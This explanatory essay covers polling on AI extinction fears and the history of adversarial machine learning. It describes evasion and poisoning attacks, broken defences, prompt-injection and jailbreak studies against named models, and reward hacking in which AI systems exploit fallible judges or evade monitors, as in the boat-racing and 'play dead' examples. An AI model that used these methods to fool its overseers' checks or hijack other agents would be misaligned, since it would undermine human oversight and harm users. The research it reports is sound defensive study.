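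The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, dismissed the scenario itself in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), but thought Coxon was well placed to say what people at the two companies were thinking, even if not all of them thought it. Others conflated what these people believed with whether it was true, and Marcus seems right to separate the two. The posts are good evidence that some people who build AI are afraid, but they contain almost no new evidence about the danger.

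Journalists then had to explain p(doom) to readers who had never heard of it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives estimates ranging from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to LeCun's view that such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton had lowered his estimate from 50% in 2023 to between 10% and 20%, and he told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Inside a laboratory, 10% can express great uncertainty about something unprecedented, but to the public it can sound like an aircraft maker's head of safety giving its next plane a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

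### What the polls asked

Several pollsters asked Americans about extinction that month. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll that began five days after Coxon's posts. YouGov had repeated its question from 2023, and its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* breaks the answers down by politics. Earlier in the year, YouGov had also asked about technology in general.

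| Poll | Dates | Sample | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | The same | 43% |
| MarketingProfs, from YouGov | 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | The same | 36% |
| YouGov | 18 February to 1 March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | Concern that "a technology" will do so | 41% |
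| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| YouGov | 2026 | US adults | Concern that AI will cause the end of humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| The Express Tribune, from Politico | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great a risk there is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
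| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Most of the gap between 27% and 73% probably comes from the wording. The Argument asked what voters expected to happen. Quinnipiac asked about concern over systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, and a person who put the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be somewhat concerned. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, because it can describe how likely people think an outcome is or how bad they think it would be. Coxon's posts came between the two polls and may explain some of the gap, but we can't tell how much because the pollsters asked different groups different questions.

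In Politico's poll, 26% called the risk moderate, 20% called it significant and 17% called it "almost certain". The last group is surprisingly large, since even among the leaders of the existential-risk movement the median estimate was only 25%. Some people in that group may really expect AI to destroy humanity, but others probably chose the strongest answer to show that they dislike AI or distrust the companies that make it.

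YouGov asked the same question in 2023 and 2026, so its polls can show whether people became more worried. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the share of liberals had risen by 19 points, while the share of conservatives had barely changed. If people were simply reacting to better models or new arguments, conservatives should have become more worried too.

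Party loyalty may explain part of the split, because President Trump has promoted AI and dismissed warnings about extinction. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, this had shifted to 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). Confidence across the whole population hardly changed. Concern about extinction still crosses party lines, however. In Politico's poll, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk.

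### A percentage or "1 in X"

Polls that ask for a number are even more fragile. In research published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X", and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times as high as the second:

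$$\frac{0.05}{1/15{,}000{,}000} = 750{,}000$$

The question was about extinction from any cause, but there is little reason to think that people's estimates for AI alone are more robust. The institute also changed both the form of the answer and the examples at once, so this comparison cannot show which had more effect, though both plausibly had some. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely and has to write a percentage may put 1 or 5, because smaller percentages don't come easily to mind. The lightning example draws attention to much smaller numbers, and may lead people to think that a sensible answer is similarly small.

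The lower figure is poor evidence of what people really believe. One in 15 million is roughly the chance of matching six numbers out of 49 with a single lottery ticket, which seems far too low for all possible causes of extinction combined over most of a century. Most people probably have no numerical estimate until someone asks for one, and then construct it from whatever is in the question. Polls that offer words such as "moderate" or "somewhat" avoid false precision, but each respondent has to decide what the words mean.

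### How much people care

How highly people rank a worry is a better guide to its depth than whether they say they have it. Of the voters The Argument surveyed, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, and 25% thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who did both. Since 6% ranked AI in their top two, most of those who did so did not think extinction was likely and must have had other reasons, such as jobs. Rounding makes these shares approximate, but people who thought extinction was likely seem to have been only slightly more likely than everyone else to rank AI as a top issue.

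Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger remains theoretical to people until they see its effects in their own lives. That would explain why rent or medical bills come first. Some voters may also expect extinction only in the distant future, or doubt that any politician could prevent it. Whatever the reason, someone who believed in the danger as strongly as Coxon or Hubinger does would hardly leave AI out of the top two. Many of the 27% therefore probably hold the belief only weakly.

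More people worry about other dangers than about human extinction from AI. When YouGov asked about technology in early 2026, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, twice the share who were concerned about human extinction. In 2023, at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did.

Many of those who fear catastrophe worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Similarly, more researchers name malicious use than existential risk as their main worry. Quinnipiac's question made respondents choose, though, so many of the 52% may fear autonomous agents as well. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that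 AI models will act on their own to harm people.

Support for stricter rules is very broad. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so some people may want regulation merely because they distrust those leaders. Answers about a pause depend on the options offered. Politico offered two, and 48% chose to pause development because AI was already "good enough", while 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Some of Politico's 48% would probably have chosen a slowdown if that had been an option.

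### An evening at Harvard

If many people hold the worry loosely, a good argument should be able to change their views. Kestin and Soares (2026) tested this in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, using the audience at a talk Harvard hosted on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

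About 180 people came, and 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies could carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, an apparent jump of 20 points that is partly an effect of the wide ranges. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer.

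| How much people already knew | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers to the arguments changed their estimates most and gained the most confidence in them. People who already knew the arguments well mostly kept their estimates, unsurprisingly, since the evening offered them less that was new. The fall among self-described experts comes from just two people and may mean nothing. The groups started with similar estimates and the newcomers left with higher ones than the experts, so the newcomers were not merely catching up with people who knew more.

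The study shows that a single evening can change the opinions of people who know little about the subject, but its participants had all chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The comparison leaves out half of the audience. There was no control group, and nobody asked the participants again a month later, when the effect might have faded. Some may have felt obliged to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even anonymously. Soares, who gave the talk, also helped to analyse its effect. The brief texts that Field gave to AI researchers in 2025 hardly changed their opinions, and forecasters who debated the subject for much longer did not come to agree either. Personal contact and an hour of discussion may be more persuasive than a page of text, or newcomers may be easier to persuade.

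Before the talk, 93% of the 89 already agreed with the Statement on AI Risk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a national poll for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. YouGov found in 2023 that only 43% to 46% of respondents were concerned about extinction, so many people evidently endorse the statement without being worried themselves.

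### Votes

Politicians reacted within days of Coxon's posts, which came eight weeks before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while Bernie Sanders, already working on a bill to pause AI development, arranged a briefing for senators. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

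Fear of extinction probably didn't decide many contests. In June, only about 2% of registered voters both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues. Coxon's posts may have raised that share by November, but it would have had to grow several times over to matter outside close races. The two parties' supporters also held similar views on regulation. According to Rutgers, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. A voter who fears AI has little reason to switch parties if both candidates promise safeguards.

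Data centres had a much better chance of changing votes, because they affect particular places and household bills. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% of respondents worried that the centres would raise electricity prices. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both welcomed the industry, but over the summer they moved to pause or restrict building. A vote against a candidate who supports data centres could easily be mistaken for a vote against AI in general, so election results are a poor measure of how many people fear extinction.

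### The public and the people who build AI

Working in technology makes little difference to this worry. In YouGov's survey from early 2026, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. They were also more likely to say they were not concerned, by 51% to 45%, so fewer were undecided. The worry doesn't seem to depend on ignorance of AI either. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI feared that it might end humanity, compared with 36% of all adults. Both surveys relied on what people said about themselves, and some may have overstated their knowledge.

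Americans also largely accept the first step of the argument for existential risk, that technology will become more intelligent than people. In a YouGov poll, 19% said this had already happened, another 46% thought it likely to happen eventually, and 23% thought it unlikely. Tech workers gave similar answers.

The public and practitioners disagree much more about what AI is good for. In 2025, Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe, for *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026). Among the public, 90% opposed letting companies train models on copyrighted work without consent, compared with 64% of practitioners, and 74% strongly disagreed that AI can be creative, compared with 32% of practitioners. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people exchange surveys, so their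 percentages do not represent any country's population. But the Pew Research Center found a similar gap in a much larger American survey in 2024, in which AI experts were considerably more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on medicine, education and the economy.

Many conference authors in 2023 were optimistic about medicine and also feared extinction. They seem to differ from the public in their opinion of the public's fears, which more than half of them attributed mainly to misunderstanding.

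Pollsters elsewhere have often asked about more immediate dangers. Loakman and Lin describe a 2023 survey of 122 people in Germany, in which respondents judged how likely various effects of AI were and how much they would mind them. Their most critical concern was cybersecurity.

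## What had security research shown about machine learning?

Security researchers have attacked machine-learning systems since about 2004, a decade before the Puerto Rico meeting, mostly without mentioning extinction. They found that people who search for a model's mistakes can nearly always find some, however accurate the model is in ordinary use. They also found that most defences stop working once the attacker knows about them.

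### Spam filters and malware detectors

The first targets were spam filters. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a filter and still leave it readable. Spammers were learning the same thing by trial and error, misspelling words that filters associated with spam and adding words common in legitimate mail. In 2005 they began putting the whole message in an image, which filters that read only text would miss. Developers then wrote software to read text in images, and spammers covered the images with random noise, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots.

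Security companies also used machine learning to spot malicious software, whose authors could rewrite their code however they liked as long as it still did its job. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked more generally whether machine learning is suitable where someone has a reason to deceive it. They separated attacks on a finished model from attacks on its training. Carlini, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a lecture for students, adds two kinds of attack that reveal private information:

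| Attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input so that the finished model gets it wrong |
| Poisoning | Changes the training data so that the model later makes mistakes |
| Training-data extraction | Studies the model to recover data it learned from |
| Model stealing | Studies the model's outputs to work out its weights |

Machine-learning security had its own workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2007, nine years before the first such workshop on AI safety that Krueger recalls. Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers date the field from 2014, and that deep-learning researchers rediscovered earlier findings.

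### Why tiny changes fool a model

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) brought the problem to a much larger audience. The researchers could make an image-recognition network misclassify a picture by changing it so slightly that people hardly noticed. The same altered picture could fool a second network trained on different images, so an attacker might not need access to the target network. In a talk from about 2024, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini gives the example of a network that correctly labels a photo of a tabby cat with 88% confidence, then labels a nearly identical copy as guacamole with 99% confidence.

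Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that needs only simple arithmetic. Early spam filters and many other classifiers are linear, which means that they multiply each input by a weight and add up the results to get a score, written w·x. For an image, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the model might answer "cat" whenever the score is above zero. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most a small amount, ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker increases every input that has a positive weight and decreases every input that has a negative one:

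$$w \cdot (x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)) - w \cdot x = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

The changes are tiny, but they all push the score in the same direction. With 1,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 (ignoring plus and minus signs) and an ε of 0.01, the score rises by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0. Reversing every change lowers the original score by 1.0, so a picture that scored 0.6 and counted as a cat would score −0.4 and no longer count as one.

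Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.1, random changes would typically move the score by only about 0.03. A model can therefore work well on a grainy photo and still fail on one that someone has altered deliberately. The effect of deliberate changes also grows with the number of inputs, and most photos have far more than 1,000.

The experiments fitted this explanation. A linear model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of unaltered images. Goodfellow and colleagues then shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range. People could still read the digits easily, but the model misclassified 99% of them. A neural network trained to recognize all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of altered images. Training it with random noise barely helped, but training it on altered images cut its error rate on them to 17.9%.

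But deep networks are not linear, so Goodfellow and colleagues had to assume that they behave almost linearly close to any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption but found that the networks were less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic is correct for linear models, but for deep networks it is at best part of the explanation.

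### Defences that failed

Researchers proposed dozens of defences, and a few others specialised in breaking them. One of the most promising defences was defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the probabilities the first one assigns to each possible answer, in the hope that the second will have fewer blind spots. In its original tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced stronger attacks that succeeded against it every time.

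Other researchers tried to detect altered images instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors against attackers who knew nothing about the detector, knew how it worked, or had a complete copy of it. One detector caught 98.5% of altered images of digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker with a complete copy fooled it every time, and needed to alter the images only about 10% more than if there had been no detector. Five of the ten detectors added no protection against such an attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

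Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. All nine papers claimed that their defences could withstand an attacker with full access to the model, though none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences worked mainly by hiding the gradient, which shows an attacker how to change each input. Athalye and colleagues worked around this and broke six completely and the seventh partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

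One of the two remaining defences was adversarial training, which generates the most damaging inputs it can find while the model is learning and trains the model to classify them correctly. It was the best of the nine, but the model classified only 47% of attacked images correctly, whereas an ordinary network gets about 95% of untouched ones right. In slides on the lessons of this work, Carlini (2019) compared the standards of different fields. Cryptographers aim to hold an attacker's chance of success to 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> and consider a system broken if someone raises it to 1 in 2<sup>127</sup>, though an attack would still be hopeless in practice. In machine learning, the attacker's chance starts at one in two, and a defence counts as broken only when attacks always succeed.

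Later defences often repeated old mistakes. Carlini found in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?* that new defences also hid the gradient, even though the researchers who proposed them argued at length that they did not. In the talk from about 2024, he broke a defence from a top security conference by changing one character in the defence's own test code, which cut its accuracy from 92% to 5%. He conceded that one can always pick out a bad paper, but the best defences had also improved little after 2020. By his count, researchers had written nearly 10,000 papers on the task, which any five-year-old can do.

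Part of the reason, as Athalye and colleagues point out, is that an attacker has to find only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none. Researchers also tended to test their defences against existing attacks, which had not been designed for those defences. *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020) concludes that a proper test has to be tailored to each defence and cannot be automated. This takes time and skill, and the defence's inventor, who is best placed to do it, has the least to gain from breaking the defence.

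### Attackers nobody had met

Goodfellow, who had helped to start this line of research, also helped to write the most thorough criticism of it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes too small for people to notice, and found no compelling example. Many papers mentioned an attacker who makes self-driving cars crash by subtly altering a stop sign, but it would be much easier to cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway because the wind blows some over. People who illegally stream boxing matches do try to fool copyright-detection software, but they can crop the picture noticeably because their viewers don't mind.

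Protection against tiny changes could make a system less secure. Many of the defences made the model worse on ordinary images, which helps an attacker who submits unaltered pictures until one gets through. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence then available for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the usual rules. When they altered only the background, the defended model got every image wrong. For another defence, they reproduced a calculation showing that it was worth using only if an attacker was present at least 7.1% of the time.

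Goodfellow's co-authors argued that a model with more errors should be easier to attack, but he thought it mattered more how easily an attacker could find and repeat the errors. He had meant the rule about tiny changes as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. Instead, the best solutions were fitted to the rule and gave little protection against other attacks.

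The criticism is convincing as far as security is concerned, but it doesn't make adversarial examples unimportant. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019) distinguishes unsolved research problems from real-world threats, and points out that journalists and policymakers often confuse the two. Adversarial examples were clearly an unsolved research problem, whether or not any criminal had a use for them.

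Carlini (2021) urged colleagues to move on to real systems, such as malware detectors and ad blockers, where the attacker can see little of the model and the size of a change to the input hardly matters. Academic researchers were slow to change. Apruzzese (2023) counted 88 papers on attacking machine learning among the 1,549 that the four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021, and 78 of the 88 considered only deep learning. Facebook's spam detection, by contrast, combined several layers of machine learning and ordinary rules, and an attacker had to get past all of them.

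### The same lesson with language models

Language models gave attackers more opportunities. The models learn from text across the internet, so an attacker may be able to poison them by publishing a web page. They may also reveal private data they have memorised. Users can try to jailbreak them, and strangers can hide instructions in the email and web pages that agents read (prompt injection).

Defences also became harder to test. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that image research had clear rules, such as changing no pixel by more than 8 parts in 255 and checking whether the label changes. Chatbot research has no such definition of a "harmful" answer, and a person can type anything into a chatbot. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, but attackers can fool that model too. Companies also update their models without notice, so researchers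 cannot be sure of repeating an earlier result. Automatic searches for attacks, which had worked well on images, were much weaker on text. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues found that existing text attacks could not reliably defeat a chatbot's safety training, but that altering a picture could make a model that also accepted pictures produce hateful text.

Many researchers therefore tested their defences against fixed lists of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) called this worse than the practice of a decade earlier. The team of 14, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks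 succeeded.

| Kind of defence | How it is meant to work | Example | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Reminds the model of the user's request | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training | Trains the model further on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering | Uses a second model to flag suspicious text | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | Runs a test the attacker is not supposed to know about | MELON | 95% |

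The old fixed attacks had succeeded only 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Knowing more about a defense also helped the attacker. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when they used no information about its design and 95% when they used all of it. People were still the best attackers. In an online competition held by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants together succeeded on every test in a subset, while an automated search succeeded on 69% of them.

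Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves a lot of computing power and tested each defence separately. They showed that these defences can be broken, but not how often criminals would break them. They still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because filters stop unskilled attackers.

### Prompt injection in 2026

By mid-2025 the old fixed attacks no longer worked on new frontier models, and in 2026 skilled people began to struggle as well. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Only 8,648 attempts succeeded, about 3%, but every model failed at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at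 least one success.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) then asked whether the problem was nearly solved. They attacked seven models using a team of 16 AI agents that shared notes on what had worked. They tested the attacks in 100 invented situations. In one, a user asks an assistant to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it enter figures in a health tracker instead. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of the situations when the attackers had 150 tries and in 66% when they had up to 320. The other six models, three older versions of Gemini and three Chinese models, resisted in only 1% to 10% of situations when the attackers had up to 320 tries.

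More capable attackers succeeded much more often. Older Gemini models found almost no successful attacks on Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries, but Argon succeeded against itself in 13% of situations. Defences that hold today may fail when attackers get better models, even if the defended model stays the same.

These figures probably overstate the danger to customers. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google puts around its models. They also chose harmless goals, because they were testing whether a model follows an attacker's instructions rather than whether it recognises harm. A model might refuse a harmful instruction from the same attacker. In a separate test with Google's protections on, a different attacking model succeeded against an older Gemini model in 6 of 80 situations within 25 tries.

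OpenAI was more optimistic. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI attacker that improves by playing against the model it attacks. OpenAI used it to make GPT-5.6 "highly robust" to prompt injection. The approach resembles adversarial training, the best of the defences that Athalye and colleagues tested in 2018, so there is reason to expect it to do better than training on a fixed list of attacks. But Kurakin and colleagues did not test OpenAI's models, and the field's history is a good reason to wait until outsiders have tried to break them before accepting OpenAI's claim.

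The other promising approach is to rely less on the model. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapted to them. The filter PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack in one set of tests, but adapted attacks got through 28% of the time. Some defences that restrict what the whole system can do held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar in more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that depended on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This success may not carry over to agents, because spotting a secret in a reply is much easier than deciding whether an agent should send a particular email.

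The full title of the paper by Rando and colleagues says that the field "is not making any progress" on language models. That now seems too strong for prompt injection, since the newest Gemini model is much harder to attack than earlier ones. But a defence that fails against a persistent attacker in a third of cases would not satisfy a security engineer.

### What counts as evidence

Security researchers value a demonstrated attack above almost any argument. They usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because designs tend to leak. This principle goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. They give much less weight to failed attacks. For example, *RAISED* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection and reports that an adaptive attack on it made no progress in most tests. The paper says this is "not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims only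 that the defence stopped fixed attacks.

Researchers also expect a stated threat model, and Gilmer and colleagues wanted more. They accepted that researchers should anticipate hypothetical threats, but thought anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing real example of it.

The extinction worry of 2015 met none of these standards, because the attacker would be a system that did not exist yet. Spammers and malware authors, by contrast, were already making money.

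Researchers who came to the subject through deep learning had other motives. The 2013 discovery had nothing to do with security at first, and many researchers wanted to know why networks that did as well as people on ordinary images failed so strangely on altered ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists three common reasons to study defences: to stop real attackers, to learn how badly a system can fail in the worst case, and to measure how far machines still are from human abilities. Preventing extinction is not among them, although some researchers later argued that robustness also matters for existential risk.

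Even adversarial examples seemed remote to many companies. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of them, but practitioners said the subject "looks futuristic". Researchers struggling to persuade companies that such attacks mattered had little reason to bring up superintelligence as well.

A few people worked on both security and extinction risk. Sutskever co-wrote the 2013 paper on adversarial examples, ten years before he signed the Statement on AI Risk. Hendrycks's centre published that statement. He had earlier proposed a way to detect adversarial examples, at a time when Carlini and Wagner were breaking such detectors.

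## Does protecting models against attack also reduce existential risk?

Since about 2017, some researchers who worry about existential risk have argued that security research on machine learning is directly relevant to it. Their main concern is AI systems fooling other AI systems, rather than hackers. Developers increasingly use one system to train or monitor another, and a system that can fool its judge may learn the wrong goal. The reasoning is sound, and experiments with the board game Go suggest that judges won't become hard to fool just by becoming more capable. But a model could resist every attack and still have bad goals, so security can solve only part of the problem.

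### Adversarial examples as a safety problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treated safety as a matter of accidents. Less than a year later, Goodfellow and five co-authors included deliberate attacks as well. In OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), they called adversarial examples a concrete safety problem that researchers could work on immediately. People who thought about AI safety usually asked how to control agents far more intelligent than humans, but nobody had such an agent to test. Adversarial examples showed that even simple systems already behaved in ways their designers did not intend. For example, an attacker could alter the screen of the video game Pong too subtly for a person to notice, and a trained agent would move its paddle down instead of up.

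People worried about extinction were interested in these attacks. That May, the Future of Life Institute published Krakovna's conference report, *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, which described attacks that might stop a self-driving car from recognising pedestrians. But at this stage the link to existential risk was only an analogy. A misread photograph and a superintelligence with bad goals are both examples of unintended behaviour, but that category is broad enough to include a spreadsheet crashing. Work on preventing misread photographs would reduce the danger from a superintelligence only if the two problems shared a mechanism.

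In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues divided ML safety into robustness, monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment, and "systemic safety", which covers the setting in which people use a model, including ordinary computer security. They put most emphasis on rare and long-term risks. They listed robustness as a separate area but also argued that alignment depends on it.

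### A judge that can be fooled

In reward modelling, a second model scores the first model's answers. Its scores are sometimes wrong, and training rewards the first model for a high score whether or not the answer deserved it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system trained to maximise a learned score has an incentive to find the errors in it, much as an attacker searches for adversarial examples. The system need not be clever or malicious, because the training process does the searching. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to get a high score while going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.

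A simple calculation shows how much a judge's errors can matter. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and its developers keep the one with the highest score. Each score S is the answer's true quality Q plus an error E. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so:

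$$S = Q + E, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\max S] \approx \sqrt{2} \times 3.24 \approx 4.6, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

The last equation holds because quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a score. The winning answer scores about 4.6, of which only about 2.3 is true quality and the rest is error. The judge's errors average zero across all 1,000 answers, but picking the top score favors answers that the judge overrates.

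The result depends heavily on how large the judge's errors are:

| Standard deviation of the judge's errors | Winning score | True quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

The worst judge gives the highest score to the worst winner, so a developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that this judge had produced the best model.

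This calculation assumes that the 1,000 answers are random, whereas training pushes the model towards higher scores at every step. Deliberate changes to an input can add up where random ones mostly cancel out, so training may find larger errors than random sampling would. Even so, the winning answer in the calculation is far better than average. With a million answers instead of 1,000, its true quality would rise to about 3.4, and the error would rise by the same amount. More selection makes things worse only if some of the judge's errors are far more extreme than any real difference in quality. If one meaningless phrase could earn 50 points, for instance, the search would eventually settle on that phrase. How dangerous a fallible judge is therefore depends on its worst errors, which are the ones security researchers look for.

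Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) connected protection against attack to existential risk in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They expect that future systems may pursue goals set by a second AI that stands in for human values. A powerful system would exploit any weakness in that second AI, and could pursue the resulting goal to an extreme nobody wanted. If cheating were hard enough, the system would have to do what its designers meant. Defenses don't have to be perfect to help, because each weakness researchers remove makes cheating harder.

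The same reasoning applies to systems that monitor other systems. A monitor that is right about ordinary behaviour may be useless against a system that has learned what the monitor checks for. Volkswagen, for example, built cars that reduced their emissions only during tests. Even very simple programs can develop similar behaviour. Hendrycks and colleagues describe digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" when a monitor was checking them and behaved differently afterwards.

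How much this matters depends on how developers use the judge. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, rates the risk of exploitation for several ways of using a "helper" model to align a main model. The risk is high when developers train the main model on the helper's scores, as in reward modelling. It is low to medium when the main model copies human examples, or when the helper only inspects a finished model. But if developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes the helper's inspection, they are selecting for models that can fool the helper. FAR.AI calls its ratings subjective, and they are best read as a guide to where robustness matters most.

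People can also correct a judge during training, by marking down answers that exploit its errors and retraining it. The judge then only has to be right about the answers the model currently gives. This probably explains why reward modelling produces useful chatbots even though its judges are easy to fool. FAR.AI replies that a model may find new errors faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool the people too. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that people cannot check, where they would also most want an AI judge.

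### Superhuman Go programs that amateurs could correct

A more capable judge might make fewer exploitable mistakes, in which case ordinary progress in AI would solve the problem. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. Go programs looked hard to attack because they train against opponents trying to beat them, and an attacker can only place stones or pass.

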